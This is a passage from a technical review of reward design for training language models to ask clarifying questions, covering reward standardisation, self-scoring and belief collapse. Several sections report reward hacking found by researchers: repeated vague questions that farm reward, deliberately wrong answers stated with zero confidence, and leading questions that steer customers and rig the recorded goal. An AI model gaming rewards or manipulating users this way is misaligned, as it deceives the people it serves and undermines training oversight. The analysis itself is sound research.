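A weight of 0.1 in one method and 0.3 in another can't be compared without knowing when each program standardises the rewards. Suppose R is the outcome reward, I the information gain and w the weight. A program can add the two rewards and then standardise the sum:

$$A = \frac{(R + wI) - \text{mean}(R + wI)}{\text{sd}(R + wI)}$$

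Here, a larger w makes information count for more. Auzina and colleagues do this, which is why their weight had such a strong effect. A program can also standardise each reward first and then add them:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)} + \beta\,\frac{wI - \text{mean}(wI)}{\text{sd}(wI)}$$

In this version, w multiplies both the top and the bottom of the second fraction, so it cancels. Only β affects the balance.

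Li and colleagues' CIGAsk uses the second version. It multiplies each information gain by 0.3, but standardising cancels this coefficient. If two questions gain 1.5 and 0.5 nats, their rewards are 0.45 and 0.15, and the standardised values are +1 and −1, as they would be with a coefficient of 3. The balance between information and outcome depends on the later multiplier. Li and colleagues set it to 1, which gives the two terms about the same scale, and report no test of other values. Their bonus for asking about ambiguous requests is also 0.3, but its size matters because the program adds it to the outcome reward before standardising.

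The training settings include a penalty of 0.3 for badly formed questions. If the program standardises this penalty together with the gains, the coefficient of 0.3 does not cancel completely. It determines how much worse a badly formed question scores than a merely uninformative one, but not how much information counts relative to the outcome.

Li and colleagues also limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats before multiplying it. These limits do affect training, because they change the gains relative to one another. Suppose a question has an even chance of gaining 2 nats or losing 3. It loses half a nat on average, but the limits turn that into an average gain of 0.75. Like clipping at zero, the limits protect training from extreme values but make risky questions look better than they are.

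Standardising also hides how large the gains are. Two questions that gain 0.02 and 0.01 nats get the same scores, +1 and −1, as two that gain 2 and 1 nats, so a negligible difference counts as much as an important one.

Of the extra terms that Auzina and colleagues added to stabilise training, the penalty of 0.05 per turn helped most. Subtracting the average would also remove this penalty if every game received the same amount on a given turn. The penalty can only have an effect if it differs between games, for example because it depends on a game's total length or because games that have ended count as zero.

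#### Which turns to compare

The same information signal can help or hurt depending on which turns the program compares. Chen and colleagues tested this with search agents, which look up documents to answer factual questions. They started from IGPO, Wang and colleagues' method, which standardises the gains from all turns together with the final outcome. The first search usually gains the most because the agent knows little beforehand. Suppose two attempts gain 0.30 and 0.20 from their first searches, and 0.05 and 0.02 from their second searches.

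| Search | Gain | Standardised with all searches | Standardised with the same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, attempt A | 0.30 | +1.39 | +1 |
| First, attempt B | 0.20 | +0.51 | −1 |
| Second, attempt A | 0.05 | −0.81 | +1 |
| Second, attempt B | 0.02 | −1.08 | −1 |

When the program standardises all four together, it reinforces the weaker first search and discourages the better second one. Comparing only searches made on the same turn avoids this. With Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues measured the share of exactly right answers to questions that require several facts:

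| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.0% |
| IGPO, all turns standardised together | 44.9% |
| Each turn standardised separately | 46.3% |
| The same, with total gains also adjusted for the number of turns | 46.7% |
| The same, with larger updates allowed for informative turns | 48.1% |

Comparing gains only between similar turns raised the information reward's performance to that of ordinary GRPO, but no higher. Most of the final improvement came from the last change, which uses information gain to set how far the model may move in a single update. With the two larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, IGPO was slightly better than GRPO even before these changes, so standardising all turns together doesn't always hurt. Kong and colleagues also standardise the gains from all turns together, so InfoPO may favour early turns in the same way.

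### High gains in failed attempts

A model can gather the right information and still fail. In *CIGPO*, a 3B model answers questions by choosing which documents to read. A frozen scorer measures how much each document raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and the final answer is scored on word overlap. Answers in the wrong format, such as those without the required tags, score −2. The table groups 3,972 attempts by result.

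| Result | Attempts | Average total gain | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct answer | 1,811 | 4.06 nats | 1.5 |
| Partly correct answer | 390 | 3.28 nats | 1.4 |
| Wrong answer | 1,251 | 2.10 nats | 1.3 |
| Wrong format | 520 | 2.97 nats | 2.0 |

Attempts with correct answers had the largest gains, so the reward tracks something useful, although easy questions may produce both large gains and correct answers. But attempts with wrong answers still gained 2.10 nats, which made the correct answer about eight times as probable to the scorer. Attempts in the wrong format gained more than that, and their documents made the correct answer about twenty times as probable. They gained more because they took more turns, and their gain per turn was about 1.5 nats, slightly less than for attempts with wrong answers.

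These gains explain why the information reward is both useful and risky. The same model trained with the outcome reward alone reached an overlap score of 0.430 after 50 steps, then broke down, and by step 150 all its answers were in the wrong format. Every attempt then earned −2, so every advantage was zero and GRPO could not recover. With the information reward, training continued and the score reached 0.518. The method used only two attempts per group, which makes it especially common for all attempts in a group to earn the same reward.

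However, the program also reinforces useful reading in attempts that never produce a valid answer. Between steps 100 and 200, the share of answers in the wrong format rose from 4.4 to 12.3 percent and the share of exactly right answers fell from 24.2 to 15.0 percent, although the overlap score improved. The planned weight on information rose from 0.1 to 0.3 over the whole run. This increase could have caused the decline, but there was only one run and no comparison at a constant weight. The program also standardises the two rewards separately, so the increase would have had no effect if the weight is applied before that step. *CIGPO* proposes excluding badly formed attempts from the information reward. That would stop rewarding attempts that collect evidence without answering properly, but it would also remove the signal that makes a group useful for training when every attempt has the wrong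 format.

### Weighting details by their effect on the task

A program can give more credit for details that affect success, instead of rewarding all information and relying on the outcome reward to correct the result. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for software repairs in *Asking What Matters*. They used 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests for each repair. GPT-5 rewrote each report three times, leaving out different kinds of detail. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate was 23.7 percent, down from 43.8 percent with the full reports.

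To find out which details mattered, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of detail present. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added.

| Kind of detail | Average size of its effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
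| Error information, such as an error message | 0.183 |
| Implementation details, such as which function to change | 0.098 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.057 |
| External references, such as documentation | 0.036 |

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The values are averages of absolute effects, so they measure how strongly each kind of detail changes the prediction, but not in which direction. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the details people most often leave out aren't the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict on this point. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of incomplete reports and error information from 33 percent, while in the table these two figures are swapped. If the table is right, the most important kind of detail is also the one most often missing.

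An important question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. A person who reports a bug can usually copy an error message but is unlikely to know the internal state of a cache. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each question was answerable, meaning that the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about behaviour a user can observe. This test is approximate, because a real user may know things they left out of the report, or may not remember everything in it.

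They used both findings to design the rewards for CLARITI, an 8B model, and also rewarded it for asking varied questions that don't repeat one another. The model asks all its questions before the coding agent starts work, and GPT-5 answers them as the simulated user. The agent solved 36.8 percent of the problems with CLARITI's questions, as many as with GPT-5's, though CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

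CLARITI's weights address a weakness of likelihood gain, which favours details that are hard to guess, whether or not they matter most. The weights are based on how the task turned out when a kind of detail was missing. This makes them similar to the value of information, but they are averages over many bug reports. An error message may be the most useful detail in general but add nothing to a report that already identifies the faulty line, and a fixed weight cannot reflect this. Estimating the weights also took hundreds of repair attempts with automatic tests, and few other kinds of request can be checked this way.

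## Tests of rewards that a model scores for itself

When the model being trained also supplies the probabilities for its reward, each update can change both the questions and the scores. Suppose a user wants the 2019 figure, and after the reply "2019" the model assigns that year a probability of 90 percent. The likelihood gain depends on the probability it assigned to 2019 before the reply.

| State of the model | Probability of 2019 before | Probability of 2019 after | Gain |
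|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 bits |
| Has learned that most users want the latest year | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 bits |
| Has come to doubt 2019 for no good reason | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 bits |

When the scorer drifts, equally good questions earn different rewards at different times, as in the fall from 0.85 to 0.17 bits. A model that starts with an unjustifiably low belief earns more for the same reply. If the model's beliefs collapse, a question can earn a reward for reducing entropy even when the reply contains no information.

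Group comparison removes part of the problem, because attempts that branch from the same conversation share a starting belief, so none can receive a higher reward just by starting lower. Drift still matters if it changes which questions the scorer ranks highest.

### Replacing a frozen scorer with the current model

To test self-scoring, Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk once with a frozen scorer and once with the current model as the scorer, keeping everything else the same. The last row of the table shows their version without any information reward.

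| Scorer for the information reward | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | .795 | .768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Current model | .607 | .359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information reward | .744 | .700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

The self-scored version did worse than the version with no information reward, and only slightly better than the imitation-trained model it started from, which scored .581. Bad questions explain part of the loss, but most of it came from requests that the model answered directly, which included most of the ambiguous ones. If 16 percent of the requests are ambiguous, the model asked a question on roughly 12 percent of all requests, so raising its F1 after asking to .768 would lift the overall score only to about .66.

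Li and colleagues again ran each version only once. The drop of .19 is about twice the largest difference between their runs with different bonus sizes, so ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation. But reinforcement learning runs sometimes break down for unrelated reasons. One run can show that self-scoring may fail badly in this setup, but not how often it fails or how large the drop is on average.

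The test also does not establish the cause. The self-scoring model's average reward rose only slightly, from .47 in the first 100 steps to .53 in the last 100, while the frozen version's rose from .62 to .78. If the model had learned to inflate its own scores, its reward should have kept rising while its answers got worse. Li and colleagues think the model received an inconsistent signal because its scorer drifted during training. That explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the drift, which would require scoring the same conversations with successive versions of the model.

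### Self-scored rewards that worked

Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scored itself, and it helped agents complete slightly more tasks. To see where its reward came from, the researchers plotted the log-probability it assigned to the customer's goal before the question and after the reply. The first curve wavered throughout training, while the second stayed well above it and the gap tended to widen. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 per token by step 200 and kept rising. This is evidence against the worry that the model would increase its reward by lowering the probability it assigned to the goal before the question.

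The plots could also mean that the scorer learned to register a larger drop in uncertainty after any reply, whatever the question. Using the trained weights to score replies to the untrained clarifier's questions would test this. The task results suggest that the questions themselves improved, because the agents that carried out the tasks had their own fixed weights and would not have done better if only the clarifier's scoring had changed.

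Auzina and colleagues checked whether their belief reward had only made the model repeat what it already did well. If so, models trained only by imitation should eventually find the same words when both kinds of model get many attempts at each word. With up to 128 attempts, the models trained with the belief reward still found more words.

Both methods score the probability of a true goal that the model cannot see. Belief collapse therefore lowers the average reward, because confident mistakes lower it more than lucky guesses raise it. Auzina and colleagues weaken this protection by setting negative gains to zero, but their model also had to win games to get the full reward.

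Self-scoring can fail even when the true goal is known, since the version of CIGAsk that failed also scored the correct answer. The results may differ because of how much else the weights had to learn. Deng and colleagues' clarifier only asks questions, whereas CIGAsk's model also learns to read tables and answer, which changes its probabilities for reasons unrelated to the questions. Auzina and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the drift. Neither group reports a run with a frozen scorer, so it is unclear whether self-scoring helped or merely did little harm.

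### Rewarding confidence without a known answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* to study rewards that a model computes from its own confidence, or from the agreement between its answers, without checking them against the correct answers. In majority voting, for example, the model attempts a problem many times and earns a reward for each attempt that gives the most common answer.

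If that answer has probability p, a complete update against this reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, each complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. An answer that starts at 40 percent reaches 64 percent after one update and 99 percent after five. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the model still converges on its initial majority answer, provided that each update raises that answer's probability and it remains the most common one. Whether the answer is correct makes no difference.

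Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At first, rewards based on majority voting worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

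Models failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 35 percent, and a hundred have 0.003 percent. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. If a model adds 100 perfectly predictable tokens to 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits, the average falls to 0.25 bits, although the extra tokens add no information. Models rewarded by majority voting declined more slowly.

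A study of programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), found a similar pattern with an entropy reward. In one run, accuracy peaked at 16.6 percent around step 30 and settled at 13.9 percent by step 160, while the answers grew towards the length limit. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse, and accuracy fell from a peak of 15.8 percent to 8.3 percent.

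He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training made the model more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Training on single problems where the highest reward usually went to a wrong attempt still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Confidence can therefore be a useful reward where the model's preferred answer is usually right. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoided the general collapse.

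These results apply only indirectly to clarifying questions, because the mathematics rewards depend on how confident the model is, while entropy reduction depends on how much its confidence changes. A model that became certain before asking would have no entropy left to remove, so its questions would receive no reward. To get a higher reward without better evidence, it would have to stay uncertain until the user replied and then become certain regardless of the reply. Kong and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison, because their reward for questions also does not depend on the correct answer. When they removed the outcome reward, Qwen3-4B performed slightly worse after training than before.

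### Whether a model's beliefs are fit to be scored

Self-scoring also assumes that the model forms sensible beliefs from the evidence. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with small models that can read images. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 and finding them empty, the model should write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and lift another cup. The simulator uses the rules to compute the exact posterior, meaning the probabilities that the evidence supports. Here, that is one half for each remaining cup.

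The table shows how often three untrained models described their belief correctly while several answers were still possible. The ranges cover the three models.

| Tasks | Names exactly the remaining answers | Names a single answer too early |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks, such as the cups | 46–78% | 13–44% |
| Two grid games | 30–50% | 37–48% |
| Puzzles seen through a small moving window | 66–74% | 3–8% |

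If a training program computed entropy from these statements, it would treat every premature single answer as complete certainty. Even when the evidence was insufficient and the models had listed several possibilities, they answered on 3 to 68 percent of turns, depending on the model and task. These results are based on beliefs the models wrote down, and the models' token probabilities might be more accurate.

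Beliefs can also get stuck. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure distance from the truth by

$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

where b(s*) is the probability that the model gives to the true answer. A fall in Ψ is the same as a likelihood gain. They assume that, once Ψ is large, the errors in a model's updates grow at least in proportion to it. Under this and some milder assumptions, they prove that a model can reach a "belief trap", where Ψ no longer falls on average. In tests of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one task, the update errors did grow with Ψ.

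A trapped model could ask an excellent question and receive an accurate reply, but fail to learn from it. A self-scored reward would then discourage the question, even though the fault lay with the model scoring it. Auzina and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that their models' beliefs improved when the models read another model's games.

Zou and colleagues' remedy is to end a training conversation when the model appears trapped. In a number-guessing game, for example, they stop when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. They reward only the outcome, so a long unproductive ending can wrongly discourage useful earlier questions. Stopping early raised the success rate of GRPO in this game from 61.3 to 91.4 percent, and that of a related method in a recommendation task from 14.7 to 55.7 percent.

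Some of the benefit of stopping early does not depend on detecting bad beliefs. In a puzzle about hidden circuits, stopping after three turns without progress raised success from 61.7 to 77.8 percent, while stopping at random with a 10 percent chance per step raised it to 69.0 percent. In the recommendation task, the stopping rule compares the model's estimate with the user's true preferences, so it requires the same information as likelihood gain.

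### Frozen, lagged and outside scorers

The CIGAsk test is the best evidence for freezing the scorer, but it comes from a single pair of runs. A lagged scorer, which slowly follows the trained model, might be stable and still recognise newly useful replies. Auzina and colleagues tried measuring gains against a lagged copy of the model, and this did worse than setting negative gains to zero. But the lagged version kept the negative gains, which had also caused trouble without any lag. A fair test would use the lagged copy and also set negative gains to zero.

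Another option is to have a separate model judge the beliefs. This prevents the trained model from changing its own scorer, but the judge may reward the wrong thing. Sin and colleagues give the example of a judge that is given the cylinder's location and scores the share of claims that are true. With two cups left, "Possible: cups 2, 4" scores one half, while "Possible: cup 4" scores 1 or 0, which also averages one half. This judge therefore does not penalise unjustified certainty, whereas the logarithm in likelihood gain would.

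Sin and colleagues also trained models using an outcome reward and a language model that judged the models' beliefs. Accuracy improved by an average of 7.9 points over the untrained models, but the trained models still gave 56 to 83 percent of their answers before they had enough evidence.

A separate checker can also be useful after training. In *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a component checks each change that an agent makes to its written belief for contradictions and unsupported claims. If it finds a problem, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, the agent revises its belief before acting. The full system, which also detects when an agent is stuck, outperformed the other methods on four sets of tasks. It contains no training reward, so these results do not show whether such a checker would make a good scorer.

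### Rewards from a computed posterior

Sin and colleagues' own method bases the reward on the exact posterior. A program uses the posterior to calculate the value of each action, and the model's reward is the log-probability that this program would choose the same action. With two cups left, the reward is about 0 for lifting one and −7.42 for guessing, even if the guess is right. The reward therefore does not depend on luck or on the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

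This training improved all three models on all three sets of tasks, by an average of 17.1 points. Three training runs of one model with slightly different settings varied by up to 4 points. The share of answers given too early fell from 76–87 percent to 44–46 percent. After training, the models answered on at most 2.2 percent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possibilities.

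The models' written beliefs did not become consistently more accurate, and directly rewarding accurate beliefs did not help either. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B after training with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | Games like those in training | Window puzzles | Simulated kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Accurate written belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
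| Well-chosen action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding the belief as well as the action made the model rely too much on the belief it had written. In the training games, when the model trained with both rewards had written a single possibility, it answered on 98 percent of turns where the evidence supported a single answer and on 95 percent where the evidence still allowed several. With the action reward alone, the figures were 83 and 44 percent.

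This approach requires a list of all possible answers and rules for what each observation implies. Cup and number games have both, but a conversation about a tax table or a holiday does not. A training program could estimate how users with different intents would reply, as Kriz and colleagues did with GPT-5, but the posterior would be only as accurate as those estimates.

### Penalties for false certainty

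Another remedy keeps the model's confidence in the reward but penalises confidence in wrong answers. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) gives a reasoning model an extra reward of

$$\begin{cases} \alpha\,e^{-H} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta\,e^{-H} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where H measures the entropy of the answer and the two positive constants set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the one in He and colleagues' formula.) Confidence therefore helps only when the answer is right.

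The formula still encourages a model to exaggerate its confidence. If the model is right with probability p, the average extra reward is e^(−H) multiplied by αp − β(1 − p). With equal constants, this is positive whenever p exceeds one half, so a model with a 60 percent chance of being right earns the most by being as certain as possible. The penalty discourages confidence only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

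A reward for honest confidence has a different weakness, which Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call confidence reward hacking. A model can answer wrongly on purpose and report that it has no confidence in the answer. For example, suppose it earns 0.3 for a correct answer plus

$$1 - (c - y)^2$$

where c is its stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right that honestly states 0.6 earns 0.94 on average. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0, it earns 1. Raising the reward for correctness from 0.3 to 1 removes the temptation, because honesty then earns 1.36. Tan and colleagues found this kind of hacking on practical datasets, while the reward schemes they designed to prevent it were resistant.

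*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses false certainty in text adventure games. One model writes claims about the game world, such as where an object is, and gives each a label from a seven-level scale that runs from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model reads these claims and chooses the next action. A third, larger model judges whether the claims follow from the observations and match the true state of the game. The first model also earns a reward for using a variety of labels, which is meant to stop it from marking everything as certain.

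With Qwen3-4B, the system completed 79.3 percent of tasks, compared with 74.0 percent for the best of the other trained models. Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered this to 65.3 percent, so degrees of uncertainty seem useful. Training the belief model only on task success lowered it to 60.8 percent, but with Qwen2.5-3B the same change lowered the completion rate by only 1.5 points. Singh and colleagues did not test removing only the reward for varied labels, so the effect of that reward is unknown. The reward could also do harm, because a model that has correctly confirmed every claim would get a higher reward by calling some of them doubtful.

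Singh and colleagues report that the labels became more accurate as a game went on. They converted the labels to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. This is still worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every claim a probability of 50 percent, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below that chance level. Their conversion may be part of the reason, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero and so gives the worst possible score to a true claim that the model labels "unknown".

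## Evidence on uninformative and leading questions

A model trained with an information reward might learn to ask empty questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", which leave the user to work out what is missing. It might also learn to ask leading questions, whose wording makes the user likely to confirm the model's guess even when it is wrong. Researchers have looked for empty questions in trained models but have rarely looked for leading ones.

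### Which questions earned the most

Kong and colleagues worried that their reward might favour broad questions, because a broad question can draw a long reply that greatly changes the model's next action without supplying the missing detail. To check, they classed questions in their training conversations as targeted if they asked for at least one item on a prepared list of task details, such as an order number or an email address, and as generic if they named no such detail, as in "How can I help you today?" They then looked at the tenth of turns with the highest rewards, both for the full method and for the version without the gate that reduces the weight on information when outcomes differ.

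| | Full method | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top tenth of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.32 | −0.06 |

With the full method, targeted questions earned clearly more reward than generic ones. Without the gate, generic questions earned slightly more. Both versions use the same formula for the information reward, so the difference must come from what the models learned. The model without the gate evidently came to depend more on the replies to its generic questions.

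The shares in the top tenth are hard to interpret on their own because Kong and colleagues do not report how common each kind of question was overall. If 60 percent of all turns were targeted questions, a 58.8 percent share of the top tenth would not show that they scored higher than other turns. The average rewards are better evidence, and they also show that a generic question still earned more than half as much as a targeted one under the full method.

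A second check, on τ²-Bench, compared the rewards for good actions with those for meaningless ones, such as repeated questions and invalid tool calls. Good actions received an average reward of 0.380, and meaningless ones 0.017. But the check counted any message that was not empty or repeated as good, so a vague question would count as good if the model asked it only once.

### When any question draws out the goal

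In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with the cooperative simulated customer that they later used for testing. The clarifier soon began repeatedly asking vague questions, such as whether the customer had any more information to provide. The simulated customer responded to each one by revealing the next part of its goal, so the rewards were high.

Suppose the customer's goal contains four details that the agent doesn't know. If the customer answers even a vague question by revealing one of them, asking "Anything else?" four times obtains all four. A question about colour obtains a detail only if the customer cares about colour, so repeating the vague question is the best strategy with this customer. The reward is still measuring the right thing here, because the replies do contain information.

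This is why Deng and colleagues trained with a strict simulated customer. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." If the clarifier sends placeholder text instead of a question, the customer replies, "Who are you talking to?" That rule suggests the clarifier had sometimes copied its template.

Deng and colleagues report no success rates for the clarifier that collapsed into vague questions, so it is unclear how much the stricter customer improved the results. They did test the final clarifier with the cooperative customer, so its success did not depend on being tested with the strict one.

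But a model that has practised only with strict users will learn that open questions are useless. If a strict user is asked "Is there anything else I should know?" and answers "No, that's all" despite having unmet requirements, that answer is false. A real customer might mention a deadline that the agent would never have thought to ask about.

Real people probably fall in between. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, one simulator gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn, while people gave 2.6. Short messages made up 29 percent of people's turns but 1 percent of GPT-4o's. These figures show that people volunteer less than an ordinary simulated user does, but not that they refuse to answer open questions.

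### Questions that give the user nothing to answer

In the failed questions in Li and colleagues' experiments, the model invented the user's reply or only restated the request, so the user had nothing to answer. Inventing the reply may be worse than not asking. If a model asks "Which period?", supplies "2018" itself and returns the 2018 figure, it has made the same guess it would have made without asking, but the conversation now looks as if the user chose the year.

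The share of failed questions roughly doubled without the bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, even though empty and useful questions earn the same bonus. A likely reason is that the information reward compares questions only with others in the same group. With the bonus, several attempts in a group usually ask something, so an empty question scores below the others. Without it, an empty question is often the only one in its group, so the information reward does not discourage it.

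Li and colleagues report the ratio but not the rates, so the failures could have risen from 2 to 4 percent of questions or from 20 to 40 percent. The second increase would be much more concerning.

### Wasted questions in general-purpose models

Knowing how often other models ask useless questions helps us judge whether an information reward makes a model ask more of them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a test whose main part has 6,287 ambiguous questions. Each comes with a list of possible meanings and the details that distinguish them. If the user asks about a contestant, for example, the missing detail might be whether the contestant is a man or a woman. When a model asks a clarifying question, a program matches it to one of these details, or marks it as unsupported if it fits none.

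A model can ask up to five questions. It scores 1 for identifying the right meaning, minus one penalty for the length of its messages and another for wasted turns. The second penalty covers unsupported questions, questions asked after the meaning is already clear, uncertain or contradictory replies from the simulated user, and never committing to an answer.

Ta and colleagues define a rate of unsupported questions but publish no figures for it. The closest indications are the number of questions and the total penalty, which the table gives for four models with a cooperative user.

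| Model | Right meaning identified | Questions per conversation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.021 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.137 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.024 |

Llama 4 Scout asked almost one more question per conversation than GPT-4.1 and identified the right meaning equally often, so its extra question was wasted, at least on average. K2-Think V2 was more extreme, asking 4.1 questions per conversation, close to the limit, and identifying the right meaning only 74 percent of the time. The penalties printed for GPT-5.4 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super are probably misprints, because they are ten times larger than the models' total scores allow.

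The models asked more questions when users were less helpful, but they did not succeed more often. With a vague user, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.98 questions instead of 1.07, and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 percent. With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, it asked 2.33 questions, and its success rate was again 67 percent.

When Ta and colleagues added a short explanation to the prompt, with examples of good and bad questions, Qwen 3.5 Flash's penalty fell from 0.032 to 0.022 and its success rose very slightly. Any information reward meant to reduce empty questions should outperform this prompt, which takes almost no effort to add. Ta and colleagues suggest using their score as a training reward but have not tried it, and nobody has reported RegretBench results for the models trained by Kong, Deng or Li and their colleagues.

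### What a leading question is worth

Suppose a customer is returning a pair of shoes and is equally likely to want an exchange or a refund. The agent asks, "You'd like an exchange, right?" Customers who want an exchange always say yes. Of those who want a refund, 80 percent also say yes, perhaps because they are in a hurry or assume a refund isn't possible.

An agent that takes "yes" at face value becomes certain that the customer wants an exchange. If it also takes "no" at face value, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero after either reply, and the question earns 1 bit. But 90 percent of all customers say yes, and only 0.5/0.9 of these, or 56 percent, want an exchange. The entropy that the evidence supports after a "yes" is therefore still 0.991 bits. After a "no" it is zero, so the question's true expected gain is

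$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.991 - 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

The agent has recorded about nine times as much information as it received. It will also serve only 60 percent of customers correctly, compared with 50 percent if it had guessed without asking. If it had asked a neutral question, "Would you like an exchange or a refund?", it would have earned the same 1 bit of entropy reduction and could have served everyone correctly, as long as customers answered truthfully.

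The table shows how the rewards change with the share of refund customers who wrongly say yes. The scorer here moves to 99 percent certainty instead of 100 percent after each reply, to keep the logarithms finite. The first row also applies to the neutral question.

| Refund customers who say yes | True information | Entropy reduction | Likelihood gain | Likelihood gain, clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
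| 0% | 1.00 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 20% | 0.61 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 50% | 0.31 bits | 0.92 bits | −0.67 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 80% | 0.11 bits | 0.92 bits | −1.67 bits | 0.59 bits |

Entropy reduction is the same in every row, so rewarding it does not discourage leading questions. The resulting false certainty resembles belief collapse, except that the user's reply seems to justify it.

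Likelihood gain falls steeply because the model loses 5.64 bits for each customer who wanted a refund but agreed to an exchange. If more than about 30 percent of refund customers give way, the leading question gets a lower reward than saying nothing. Below that, its reward is positive but still smaller than the neutral question's. Auzina and colleagues clip negative gains to zero, which removes the penalty, so the leading question always gets a higher reward than saying nothing. Li and colleagues limit losses to half a nat, which would turn the −1.67 bits in the last row into a gain of about 0.30 bits.

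The penalty also shrinks when the model's guess is usually right. If 95 percent of customers want an exchange and 80 percent of the others accept the wrong guess, the leading question gains an average of about 0.01 bits of likelihood. It is as bad as before for customers who want a refund, but they seldom appear in training. The neutral question would gain 0.27 bits, so a model that tries both should still learn to prefer it. A model that already phrases most of its questions as guesses might never try the neutral one.

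### When the question changes the recorded goal

Likelihood gain penalises steering because the training program has a record of what the customer wanted before the agent spoke. Deng and colleagues explicitly assume in their derivation that the user's intent is fixed before the agent asks the question.

Records of real conversations seldom state what the customer wanted beforehand, so a company training on them might treat whatever the customer finally accepted as the goal. With the leading question, it would then record 90 percent of conversations as requests for an exchange, including 40 percent in which the customer had wanted a refund. Every reply would match the recorded goal, so the question would earn the full 0.99 bits. The outcome reward would not help either, because the agent would appear to have given every customer what they wanted.

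Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this problem for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. An agent that learns from human feedback in this way can gain by changing the feedback. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal it arrives at depends only on facts outside the agent's control, as it does when the goal is written down before the conversation. They call a process riggable if the agent can push it towards a goal that the agent prefers. Inferring the goal from what the customer accepted is riggable, because the wording of one question raises the share of recorded exchanges from 50 to 90 percent.

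They also show that an agent in a riggable process may choose behaviour that is certain to lower its reward for every goal it might end up with. In the shoe shop, for example, suppose the agent earns an average of 0.9 when the recorded goal is an exchange and 0.4 when it is a refund, which requires more steps. The leading question adds a message, which lowers the reward by 0.05.

| | Recorded as exchange | Recorded as refund | Average reward |
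|---|---|---|---|
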